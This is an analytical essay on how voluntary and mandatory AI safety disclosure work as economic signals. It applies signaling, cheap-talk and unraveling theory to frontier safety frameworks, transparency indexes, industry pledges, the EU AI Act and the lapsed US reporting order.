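# Mandatory and Voluntary AI Transparency: What Happens to Signaling When Disclosure Becomes Law

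## Signals, disclosure and the question a mandate raises

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish two main kinds of safety document. A frontier framework describes how a company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its models. It sets out which capabilities the company would treat as dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. A system card comes out with a particular model and covers its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in 2024.

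Publication was mostly voluntary at first. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes frontier AI governance before California's 2025 statute as resting largely on voluntary commitments. Since January 1, 2026, that statute has required large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, according to *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The European Union, New York and Illinois also have disclosure laws.

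When a company publishes something it could have kept private, readers learn from both the document and the decision to publish it. If the law requires publication, readers can no longer learn from that decision, but they may see documents from companies that would otherwise have published nothing.

### One report by choice, one by law

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, publish similar safety reports. Alder's annual revenue is below $500 million, the threshold for California's duties on large developers, and no other law requires it to publish. Birch's revenue is above the threshold, so it must publish. Setting aside the difference in size, what can a reader conclude about how seriously each company takes safety?

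Both companies know things the reader does not, such as how hard their staff looked for dangerous capabilities and which warnings their managers overrode. Economists call this private information. The sender's *type* is their term for the hidden trait an observer wants to learn, which here is whether the company is careful or careless. Real companies vary in how careful they are, and one may be careful about biological weapons and careless about cyberattacks, but two types are enough to show how the inference works.

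Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers are careful, and that without a law 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones would publish. Out of 100 developers, 40 careful and 10 careless ones then publish. A reader who knows only that Alder published by choice should put the chance that Alder is careful at 40 in 50, or 80%. If Alder had stayed silent, the chance would be 20%. Birch's publication leaves the chance at the original 50%, because every developer in Birch's position publishes. Birch might well have published without a law, but the reader can't tell.

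More generally, let *p* be the share of careful developers, *a* the chance that a careful developer publishes and *b* the chance that a careless one does. The chance that a developer which publishes is careful is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

When *a* equals *b*, this reduces to *p*, and the reader learns nothing from the fact that the developer published. The *information in the act* is what observers learn from a developer's choice to disclose, whatever the disclosure contains.

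The *information in the content* is what observers learn from the disclosed facts themselves, and the arithmetic above does not affect it. If Birch reports that testers broke through its model's safeguards in a third of their attempts, readers learn something useful whether the law required the report or Birch volunteered it.

In practice, signals and disclosure are harder to distinguish than their definitions suggest. A law may name a topic but let the developer decide how much detail to give. Birch chose to print full test results where a paragraph would have satisfied the law, so the extra detail was voluntary even though the document was compulsory.

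### When an action separates the types

In the invented figures, careful developers publish more often than careless ones. This assumption needs an explanation, because if publishing makes a company look careful, careless companies have a reason to publish too.

Spence (1973) gave the standard answer in *Job Market Signaling*, with an example about education. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant is. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and the rest are worth 2. Schooling does not make anyone more productive, but it takes more effort for the less productive applicants. An amount *y* of schooling takes *y* units of effort for them and only *y*/2 for the more productive ones. Employers come to believe that anyone with at least a certain level *y\** of schooling is worth 2 and anyone with less is worth 1, and they pay accordingly.

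A less productive applicant can take a wage of 1 with no schooling, or get the schooling and net 2 − *y\**. He skips the schooling if *y\** is greater than 1. A more productive applicant nets 2 − *y\**/2 with the schooling, which is more than 1 as long as *y\** is less than 2. So for any *y\** between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the schooling, which confirms employers' belief. This is a *separating* outcome, meaning that the types act differently and observers can tell them apart.

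The result depends on the difference in cost. Spence points out that if schooling cost both groups the same, everyone would respond to the wage offer in the same way and employers could not tell the groups apart. An action can work as a signal only if it costs the worse type more.

Schooling may fail to distinguish productive applicants even when it costs them less than it costs others. Suppose it is available only in amounts of one unit or three. One unit costs so little that the less productive would choose it too, and three units cost the productive more than they gain. There is then no level of schooling that only the productive would choose.

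Spence also found *pooling* outcomes, in which the types act alike. Suppose half the applicants are of each type, and employers pay the average, 1.5, to anyone with schooling *y\** and 1 to anyone without. If *y\** is below 0.5, everybody gets the schooling because the extra pay outweighs the effort, so employers learn nothing from it. Spence concluded that a job requirement can persist even though it conveys no information and serves no function, and no law is needed to produce it.

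In the AI version of Spence's example, developers take the place of applicants, and giving outside testers access takes the place of schooling. A careful developer expects outside testers to find little that its own staff missed. A careless one risks a delayed launch and an embarrassing list of faults, so access is a greater burden for it and Spence's condition plausibly holds. The condition does not hold for a polished statement of principles, which either type can commission for the same fee. The parallel is imperfect because schooling in Spence's example served only as a signal, and with equal groups everyone would have been better off without it. Outside testers may find real faults, which is useful whatever anyone infers from the developer's decision to invite them.

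### Costly signals, verifiable facts and cheap talk

A costly signal is only one way a company can inform its readers. Bertomeu's *Truthful Communication Prior to a Sale* sorts models of communication into three families by what the sender privately knows. In signaling models, senders differ in how much they mind sending a given message. In cheap talk models, they differ in which response they want from the listener. In truthful disclosure models, they differ in which messages they can send, because nobody can send a false one.

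The last family covers *verifiable disclosure*, in which sellers can withhold information but cannot lie. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) studies markets where sellers use such information to influence what buyers do. Much of the theory concerns how buyers should interpret silence, including the "unraveling" argument that they will treat it as bad news until nearly all sellers disclose. Some information is verifiable because the evidence is hard to fabricate. In other cases, Bertomeu notes, the truth will come out later and the law can fine anyone who misreported it, so whether a claim counts as verifiable can depend on the courts as well as on the claim.

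Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined *cheap talk* as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". It can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm hiring a worker named Sally for either a demanding or an undemanding job. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and miserable in one above it, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can simply ask about her ability. If the demanding job instead pays enough that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and the firm learns nothing from the claim. When the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little, vague statements can still carry some information.

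A developer that tells regulators it takes catastrophic risk seriously is like the second Sally, because careful and careless developers alike want regulators to believe it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) makes the same point about corporate ethics statements, which can signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them reliably behave better. The developer may be closer to the first Sally when it warns a customer that a model is bad at some task, since a failed deployment would hurt them both.

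A single safety report can contain all of these. A score on a public test that anyone can rerun on the released model is a verifiable disclosure. A sentence about the company's culture of responsibility is cheap talk. A record that outside testers had the model for six weeks before launch is evidence of a costly signal, if the testers can confirm it.

Whether readers can verify a disclosure can also change over time. Zhu describes a compliance document in which the AI company Anthropic lists the changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The three earlier versions have since disappeared from the portal that hosted them, so readers without saved copies have to rely on Anthropic's account of what changed.

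### Four kinds of cost

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sorted costly signals into four kinds in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. Patell and Guest (2026) use the same four in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They come from research on how states make threats and promises believable. The kinds differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the sender's later conduct can change it. The examples in the table are CSET's, except for the escrow, which Patell and Guest discuss.

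| Kind of cost | When it falls | Effect of later conduct | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or in a stream | None | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Good conduct wins some of the cost back | Assets in escrow, which the owner recovers by keeping a promise |

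Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that sunk and installment costs would be convincing. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from convincing its rivals that they are safe, so it will accept any such cost that the restrained state accepts, and can still attack afterward. The same argument applies to companies, at lower stakes. A careless developer that hopes to escape close oversight may gain more from a reputation for safety than a careful one does, in which case an expensive testing laboratory is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Spence's condition therefore has to hold for the cost of the signal minus what each type stands to gain from it.

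Patell and Guest also observe that the standard models treat type as fixed, while a country's leaders and their aims change. Company leadership changes too, so a developer's safety spending in 2024 is evidence about the people in charge then, but not necessarily about those in charge now.

Tied hands and reducible costs hold up better in principle, because they change what the sender will want to do later. But a public promise ties a company's hands only if somebody notices when the company weakens it. Zhu compared successive versions of frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what they had changed. For 64% of material changes, the account did not let a reader see what had changed and in which direction, and for 30% it gave no indication at all. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and accounts failed to show weakenings more often than strengthenings (70%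 against 52%). A language model did the first round of coding, and only the author coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. If they are roughly right, a developer could often retreat from a published commitment with little damage to its reputation.

### Who is reading

Rosenstock lists AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators among those who read a developer's signals, and each can interpret the same signal differently. If a developer delays a launch for more safety testing, an employee worried about safety may be reassured, while a rival may see a chance to get ahead and a customer may wonder whether the product works. CSET adds that some signals are unintentional and that companies may assess the costs of signaling differently from governments, which makes misreading easier.

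A regulator that receives a confidential report learns its content, but employees, customers, rivals and the public learn at most that the developer filed something. Confidentiality also weakens tied hands, since a company that breaks a private promise faces no public embarrassment. Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as a standard case of cheap talk for much the same reason, although a regulator with the power to punish broken promises could supply the missing penalty.

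*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the state's statute, favours public disclosure so that governments, journalists, civil society and academic researchers can hold developers to account together. It also acknowledges that publication can expose security weaknesses and trade secrets. Gaps in a developer's report are therefore hard to interpret, because a careless developer can claim to be leaving out details that would help an attacker, which a careful developer has good reason to do.

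### Two answers

One view is that a mandate erases the signal. While publication was optional, a careful developer could set itself apart by publishing, and buyers, recruits and officials could act on that. Once everyone must publish, publishing no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, and the report becomes something like Spence's empty job requirement. The content may suffer too, because a careless company with good lawyers can learn what a compliant report looks like. Rosenstock warns that legal requirements in a fast-moving field tend to be out of date or too unspecific to guarantee much, and asks how much weaker the link between a signal and the conduct behind it will become when people know the signal is rewarded.

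The rival view is that a mandate sets a baseline that gives meaning to any disclosure beyond it. A mandate compels disclosure from developers that would otherwise publish nothing, and these may be the ones outsiders most need to know about. It also makes it easier for readers to judge whether a thin report falls short and to see which disclosures are the developer's own choice. California, for example, requires a developer to justify material changes to its framework but not to list each one, so readers can recognise a full marked-up comparison of the old and new texts as voluntary. Bertomeu cites a model by Hughes and Pae (2004) that combines mandatory and voluntary disclosure, in which a firm must publish a noisy figure about its value and may then choose to reveal how precise the figure is.

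The disagreement is largely about facts. If careless developers were already publishing about as often as careful ones, publication revealed little about a developer's care, and a mandate had little information to erase. If the compulsory reports contain mostly statements that nobody can check, they add little to replace whatever information was lost. The hope for a meaningful baseline also depends on there being some step above the minimum that careful developers will take and careless ones will not. Spence's example in which schooling comes in discrete units shows that such a step may not exist.

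## What voluntary disclosure revealed before the laws

A disclosure law can eliminate only information that readers were already getting when disclosure was voluntary. The unraveling argument implies that they should have been getting nearly all of it, because readers would infer that a silent company had something unfavorable to hide. If that were true of AI developers, disclosure laws would neither remove nor add much information.

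### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out what happens when a seller can withhold a fact but cannot lie about it. Suppose five developers have each tested a model for safety, and their results are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the best. Each developer knows its own result, wants as much trust as possible, and can either publish the result or say nothing. Readers know the five results but not which developer has which, so they base their trust in a silent developer on the average result among all the silent ones.

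If all five stay silent, readers estimate each one's result at 3, the average. The developers with 4 and 5 publish because their results beat that estimate. The silent developers now have results of 1, 2 and 3, so readers lower their estimate to 2. The developer with a 3 then publishes, which lowers the estimate to 1.5, and the developer with a 2 publishes too. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, so readers know its result without seeing it.

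If a law forced this last developer to publish, readers would learn nothing new, because they have already worked out the developer's result. They would not lose any information either.

### Where unraveling stops

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, added a cost of publishing. Suppose that the staff time, legal review and secrets given away to rivals are equivalent to losing 1.2 points of trust. The developer with a 5 still publishes, because it nets 3.8, more than the 3 it would get by staying silent. The average for silent developers then falls to 2.5, so the developer with a 4 publishes too, netting 2.8. The average falls again to 2. The developer with a 3 would net only 1.8 by publishing, so it stays silent, and readers cannot tell it from the developer with a 1.

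For example, if results are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and everyone with a result below *x* stays silent, readers expect a silent developer's result to average *x*/2. With a publishing cost of *c*, a developer at the cutoff is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so *x* − *c* = *x*/2 and *x* = 2*c*. A cost of 0.1 keeps the bottom fifth silent, and a cost of 0.5 silences everyone. The cost in Jovanovic's model is the same for good and bad developers, whereas schooling in Spence's model had to cost less productive applicants more. Good developers publish more often simply because they have better results to show.

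*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers senders who may have no information. Take ten developers, of which only five ran the safety test, again with results from 1 to 5. The other five have nothing to publish and cannot prove it. Suppose their models would average 3 if tested. If the developers with 3, 4 and 5 publish, seven stay silent: the five without results and the two with 1 and 2. The silent developers' models average (5 × 3 + 1 + 2)/7, or about 2.6. The developer with a 2 is better off staying silent and the developer with a 3 is better off publishing, so nobody wants to switch. This seems to describe AI well, since outsiders often can't tell whether a company ran a particular test for dangerous capabilities.

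Unraveling also depends on readers treating silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game much like the five-developer example. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or show nothing. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. Senders disclosed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed numbers.

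Senders were therefore sensible to withhold low results, because receivers judged silence too generously. If readers assume that silent developers average 2.5 when they really average 1.5, a developer with a result of 2 gains by hiding it. Outside the laboratory, customers and officials seldom find out what an unpublished test report contained, so readers of AI safety documents are probably more like the players who received no feedback.

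### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Publishing was voluntary, but many AI developers promised governments that they would do it, which ought to make a later failure to publish look worse.

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers attack their models to find flaws, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on capabilities and safety. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether they kept these promises.

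*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledges' wording. It scores each of the sixteen companies on evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

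A zero in this study means that the search found no adequate public evidence. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof of what they did, and a company may have good security reasons for saying little about how it protects its model weights. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the commitment to protect weights barely applied to them. A high score doesn't necessarily show that a commitment changed what a company did, because the company may already have been doing it.

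Even so, the range of scores suggests that signing was a poor guide to conduct, since companies that scored 83% and 13% had signed the same text. The date of signing was a better guide. Earlier signatories tended to score higher, although Apple had only about five months between signing and the cutoff.

The commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were easier to check. Signatories promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below them. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness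 in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai).

These counts put a limit on how much the act of publishing could have revealed. Suppose, as in the example of Alder and Birch, that half the developers are careful, which makes ten of the twenty. At most ten of the twelve publishers can then be careful, so publication raises the chance that a signatory is careful from 50% to no more than 83%. In that best case all eight silent companies are careless, and silence is the more informative choice. In the worst case the careful and the careless published equally often. Six of the twelve publishers and four of the eight silent companies would then be careful, and a reader would learn nothing from who published. (Careless companies might even publish more often, if they have more to gain from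 looking safe, but it would be odd to call that a signal of care.)

The truth within this range depends on how hard it was for a careless company to publish a framework, and it does not seem to have been very hard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already thought of. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

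The standard is demanding for such a young industry, though a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The scores cover what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a serious step such as a pause, so it could later do nearly anything without breaking its word. A careless developer could easily publish a document like that, so an observer who knows only that it exists should keep their estimate that the developer is careful close to 50%.

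The METR survey suggests the same. Nine of the twelve frameworks include capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. Readers therefore had to learn mainly from what each document said, and even that information was limited.

### Scores that separated developers, and scores that lasted

Several groups have tried to measure disclosure in more detail than counting documents allows. The longest series is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by Stanford researchers. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many uses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) aimed to show which developers were becoming more or less transparent and to encourage them to share more.

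Each edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about what goes into a model (such as data, labor and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. The 2023 edition scored ten companies using public information. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. For the second edition, nineteen developers were asked to submit their own reports, and fourteen did, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The average rose to 58. On average, each company made new information public on 16.6 indicators. Some of this information was favorable and easy to disclose, as when several companies clarified that they had used no human labor to create training data.

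*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, found an average score of 40.69 across thirteen companies. Only seven of the 23 companies contacted sent a report, and the researchers compiled reports for six others. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89% of the time.

The scores separated companies into three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78; Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36; and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members that were scored, all belonging to an industry body for AI safety, landed in the middle group. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a humiliating rank but see little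 reward for a high one. Signaling theory calls this clustering "pooling", and it happened among the companies whose type outsiders most want to know.

Company rankings in the Foundation Model Transparency Index changed greatly between 2023 and 2025. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second-to-last in 2025. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66. The order nearly reversed in two years, so the 2023 ranking was poor evidence of a lasting trait.

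Part of the fall in the average score from 58 to about 41 reflects changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition are unchanged, 55 are new, and the researchers made several of the rest stricter. The set of companies and the share that took part also changed. The fall is therefore weak evidence that developers became more secretive, though some did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers in 2025, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

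The index also gives a rough test of whether to read silence as bad news. The top three companies in 2025 had all submitted reports and the bottom three had not, which fits the unraveling argument. But companies that take part can improve their scores during the process, so some of the gap comes from participation itself. Anthropic submitted no report, yet it disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI did, plus others that OpenAI did not. A reader who took the missing report as a sign that Anthropic had something to hide would have wrongly ranked it below OpenAI. The companies that declined gave reasons like those in Jovanovic's model as well as simpler ones. One said that its team was too busy, and another said that it did not see itself as an AI developer.

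The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) comes closer to measuring how much companies care about catastrophe than disclosures about water use or organization charts do. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a survey of the companies up to November 8, 2025. Anthropic received a C+ (2.67, where an A is 4), OpenAI a C+ (2.31) and Google DeepMind a C (2.08). xAI (1.17), Z.ai (1.12), Meta (1.10), DeepSeek (1.02) and Alibaba Cloud (0.98) scored lower.

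These grades split the field into two groups. Almost a full grade point separates third place from fourth, while the bottom five are within a fifth of a point of one another, too close to rank confidently. The top three were also the top three in the previous edition, so the main division held between the two editions. (The institute published another edition in July 2026.) On plans for controlling AI more capable than people, no company scored above a D, and the index barely distinguished between them.

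Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the three companies that did not return the survey, have the three lowest grades. Even a careful company would have lost marks by not answering, because the index counts answering as one of its indicators and the answers gave the panel evidence it would otherwise have lacked. The low grades therefore may not mean that the silent companies had the worst practices, though they again fit that pattern.

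Put side by side, the measures do not agree on who the open companies are.

| Developer | Framework published by December 2025, from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* | Score on White House pledges, from Wang and colleagues | 2025 transparency score, from Wan and colleagues | December 2025 safety grade, from Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 60% or more | Middle group | C+ |
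| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | Middle group | C+ |
| Google | Yes | 60% or more | Middle group | C |
| Meta | Yes | 60% or more | Middle group | D |
| xAI | Yes | Did not sign | 14 | D |
| DeepSeek | No | Did not sign | Middle group | D |
| IBM | No | Below the top six | 95 | Not graded |

IBM signed the Seoul commitments and is missing from METR's list, yet no company has scored higher on transparency. xAI published a framework and tied for the lowest transparency score of 2025. Both results are valid because the measures cover different things. But a buyer or official trying to infer a developer's type from its disclosure had to choose which disclosure to look at, and that choice could reverse the conclusion.

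### A delayed launch and some late reports

Indexes add up many small choices. A single decision can reveal more when a company visibly gives something up by making it. The best-known example is Anthropic's decision not to launch a product.

Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but did not release it until March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published that month, the company explained that it had chosen to use the model for safety research first and had begun to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller.

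In a case study of how companies signal through language model releases, CSET interpreted Anthropic's delay as a costly signal. By waiting until another company had a similar product on the market, Anthropic gave up revenue and showed that it was willing to avoid a rush to release. CSET classed this as an installment cost. It was less impressed with OpenAI. It considered the GPT-4 system card a serious effort to describe the model's risks, but concluded that the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed that message.

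The delay may not have been a strong signal. Outsiders knew nothing of it in 2022 and learned of it mainly from Anthropic, when the company had a product to sell. A young company might also hold back a chatbot because it lacks the computing power or staff to serve customers, and later describe the delay as restraint. Few people in early 2022 expected a chatbot to become one of the fastest-growing products ever, so the commercial cost of waiting was hard to foresee. Still, a company that cared only about being first probably would not have waited, so the delay is fair evidence of Anthropic's priorities in 2022.

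The report then caused trouble at OpenAI, where Helen Toner, who co-wrote it for CSET, sat on the board. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained to her that the report criticized OpenAI's approach to safety while praising Anthropic's. He considered this dangerous for the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Toner defended the report as academic work. The board dismissed Altman on November 17, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. The dispute over the report was one of several, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the cause of the dismissal. Still, companies have a reason to invest in signals only if someone they care about pays attention, and Altman's complaint suggests that he thought regulators paid attention to comparisons of this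 kind.

Developers' record of publishing system cards became patchy in 2025. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published its model card, Google's term for a short system card, about three weeks later. TechCrunch reported that Google considered the launch experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The following month, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described civil society groups' worries that the company was falling short of its commitments by releasing models in a novel way.

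OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get one. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Institute was still advising DeepSeek to start publishing system cards and basic test results. On its voluntary commitments page, which was updated in July 2026, Anthropic says it publishes a system card or an addendum with each new model family, which is narrower than a promise to publish one for every model.

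In Dye's model, silence is hard to interpret when the sender may have nothing to report. Google said that it had done the tests, so the remaining explanations for the gap in its reporting are cost, haste or unwelcome results. OpenAI instead said that its model fell outside the class that needed a report. Because OpenAI defined that class itself, readers could not easily tell whether the exemption was reasonable or just convenient.

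A three-week delay is also informative only if readers know what is normal. No rule set a deadline for publishing a card, and companies could call a launch a preview or an experiment. Readers who might have treated a missing card as bad news therefore couldn't tell when to consider it missing.

### Care, or something that travels with it

Even if a developer disclosed more than its rivals, we could infer that it was careful only if being careful leads developers to disclose more, or at least if nothing else explains the pattern better. There are several other possible explanations.

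Company size is one possible explanation for the differences in scores. The six highest scorers on the White House pledges were the six Frontier Model Forum members among the signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These companies can pay for policy staff, security teams and long reports. But Apple is as large as any of them and came last, so money cannot be the whole explanation. Being at the frontier probably matters more, since journalists and officials ask only frontier companies for safety documents.

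Product strategy fits the transparency scores better. The three leaders in the 2025 index all sell mainly to other businesses, and business customers want to know where a model's training data came from before they build on it. IBM may disclose so much because its customers demand it. Companies that publish their models' weights were not consistently open about everything else. Among them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

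Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into presentation. In 2025, the researchers sent companies their initial scores and gave them a chance to respond. The companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about nineteen indicators each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained nineteen points. The companies cannot have become that much more careful in a few weeks of email and meetings. Readers did gain whatever facts the companies added, but the increase reflects the time spent on the reply more than the developer's type.

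Testing whether companies that disclose more also take more care would ideally use a measure of care that does not depend on disclosure. The closest measure in these studies is the current harms section of the December 2025 safety index, which covers models' performance on outside safety benchmarks along with matters such as privacy and watermarking. Anthropic had the best grade both for current harms (C+) and for sharing information (A−), but among the other companies a better grade in one did not reliably go with a better grade in the other. Google DeepMind and xAI both received a C for sharing information, but for current harms Google DeepMind received a C and xAI an F. Meta had the lowest grade for sharing information (D−) but did better than xAI and Z.ai on current harms.

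The pattern suggests that voluntary disclosure helped readers identify a few leaders but was a poor way to rank the other companies. A reader who used it to choose between Meta and xAI would have been close to guessing. Making the leaders' disclosures compulsory could make those leaders harder to identify, but it would remove much less information about the rest. This evidence is limited because a single panel graded only eight companies, and how a company handles ordinary harms is an imperfect guide to how it would handle a catastrophic risk.

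## What the laws require and what they leave to the developer

A few developers published frameworks and system cards before any statute required them to. The wording of the new laws determines how much of that voluntary disclosure has become routine compliance, and it leaves developers more discretion than the label "transparency law" suggests. Much of the most sensitive material goes to a government office that must keep it confidential. Developers usually decide how much to include in the documents they must make public.

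### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Companies that put such models on the European market have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Special rules apply to models already on the market before that date.

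Every provider has some basic duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have more. The main test for that class is how much computation went into training the model. The compliance guide *EU AI Act* gives the cutoff as 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A model above the cutoff is presumed to belong to the class, but its provider can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can add a model trained with less computation.

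Article 53 of the Act sets out the basic duties, which are described here from the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page as of July 27, 2026. The AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, can ask the provider for technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, and have a copyright policy.

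*Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists the model's architecture, number of parameters, acceptable-use policies and release date among the contents of the technical documentation. But the provider hands over this documentation only on request, so even the regulator may never read it.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under both articles, the authorities must keep the information they obtain confidential.

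Neither article requires a public document about safety. A developer could test its model thoroughly for help with biological weapons, give the AI Office everything it found, and publish only the summary of its training data. As far as these two articles go, a public system card is still voluntary in Europe. (Providers may follow a code of practice to show that they comply, but signing it is a choice as well.)

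Developers don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on a model if they release the model under a free and open-source license and make its weights, architecture and usage information public. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The exemption makes sense if open models come with open documentation, but the 2025 transparency index showed that they often don't.

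The Act is less clear about models that a company uses only internally. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, if a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model also counts as being on the market. The European Commission describes an exception for purely internal processes that does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act therefore does not apply to an early prototype on a researcher's machine, but it may apply to a systemic-risk model used across the company's own business. A developer whose unreleased model writes much of its research code could probably argue that the model is covered or that it is exempt.

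Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and imposing fines. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would show outsiders which developers have the heavier duties, but not what is in any developer's file.

### The federal duty that lapsed

The United States had an earlier national reporting requirement that made even less information public. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information from industry for national defense.

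The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a model, ten times the European figure. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. A cluster running at that speed would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days.

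Developers had to report what they were training or planned to train, who held the model weights, and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to make a model do harm. They had to provide the results themselves, not just summaries, which is more than any of the later state laws requires. Until official testing guidance existed, this covered any tests of whether the model could find and exploit software flaws, make biological weapons easier to obtain, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

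Commerce sent a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024, and proposed a permanent system that September. Under the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned to do in the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep reporting until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed. Commerce would have treated all the reported information as confidential.

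President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), before Commerce had finalized the rule.

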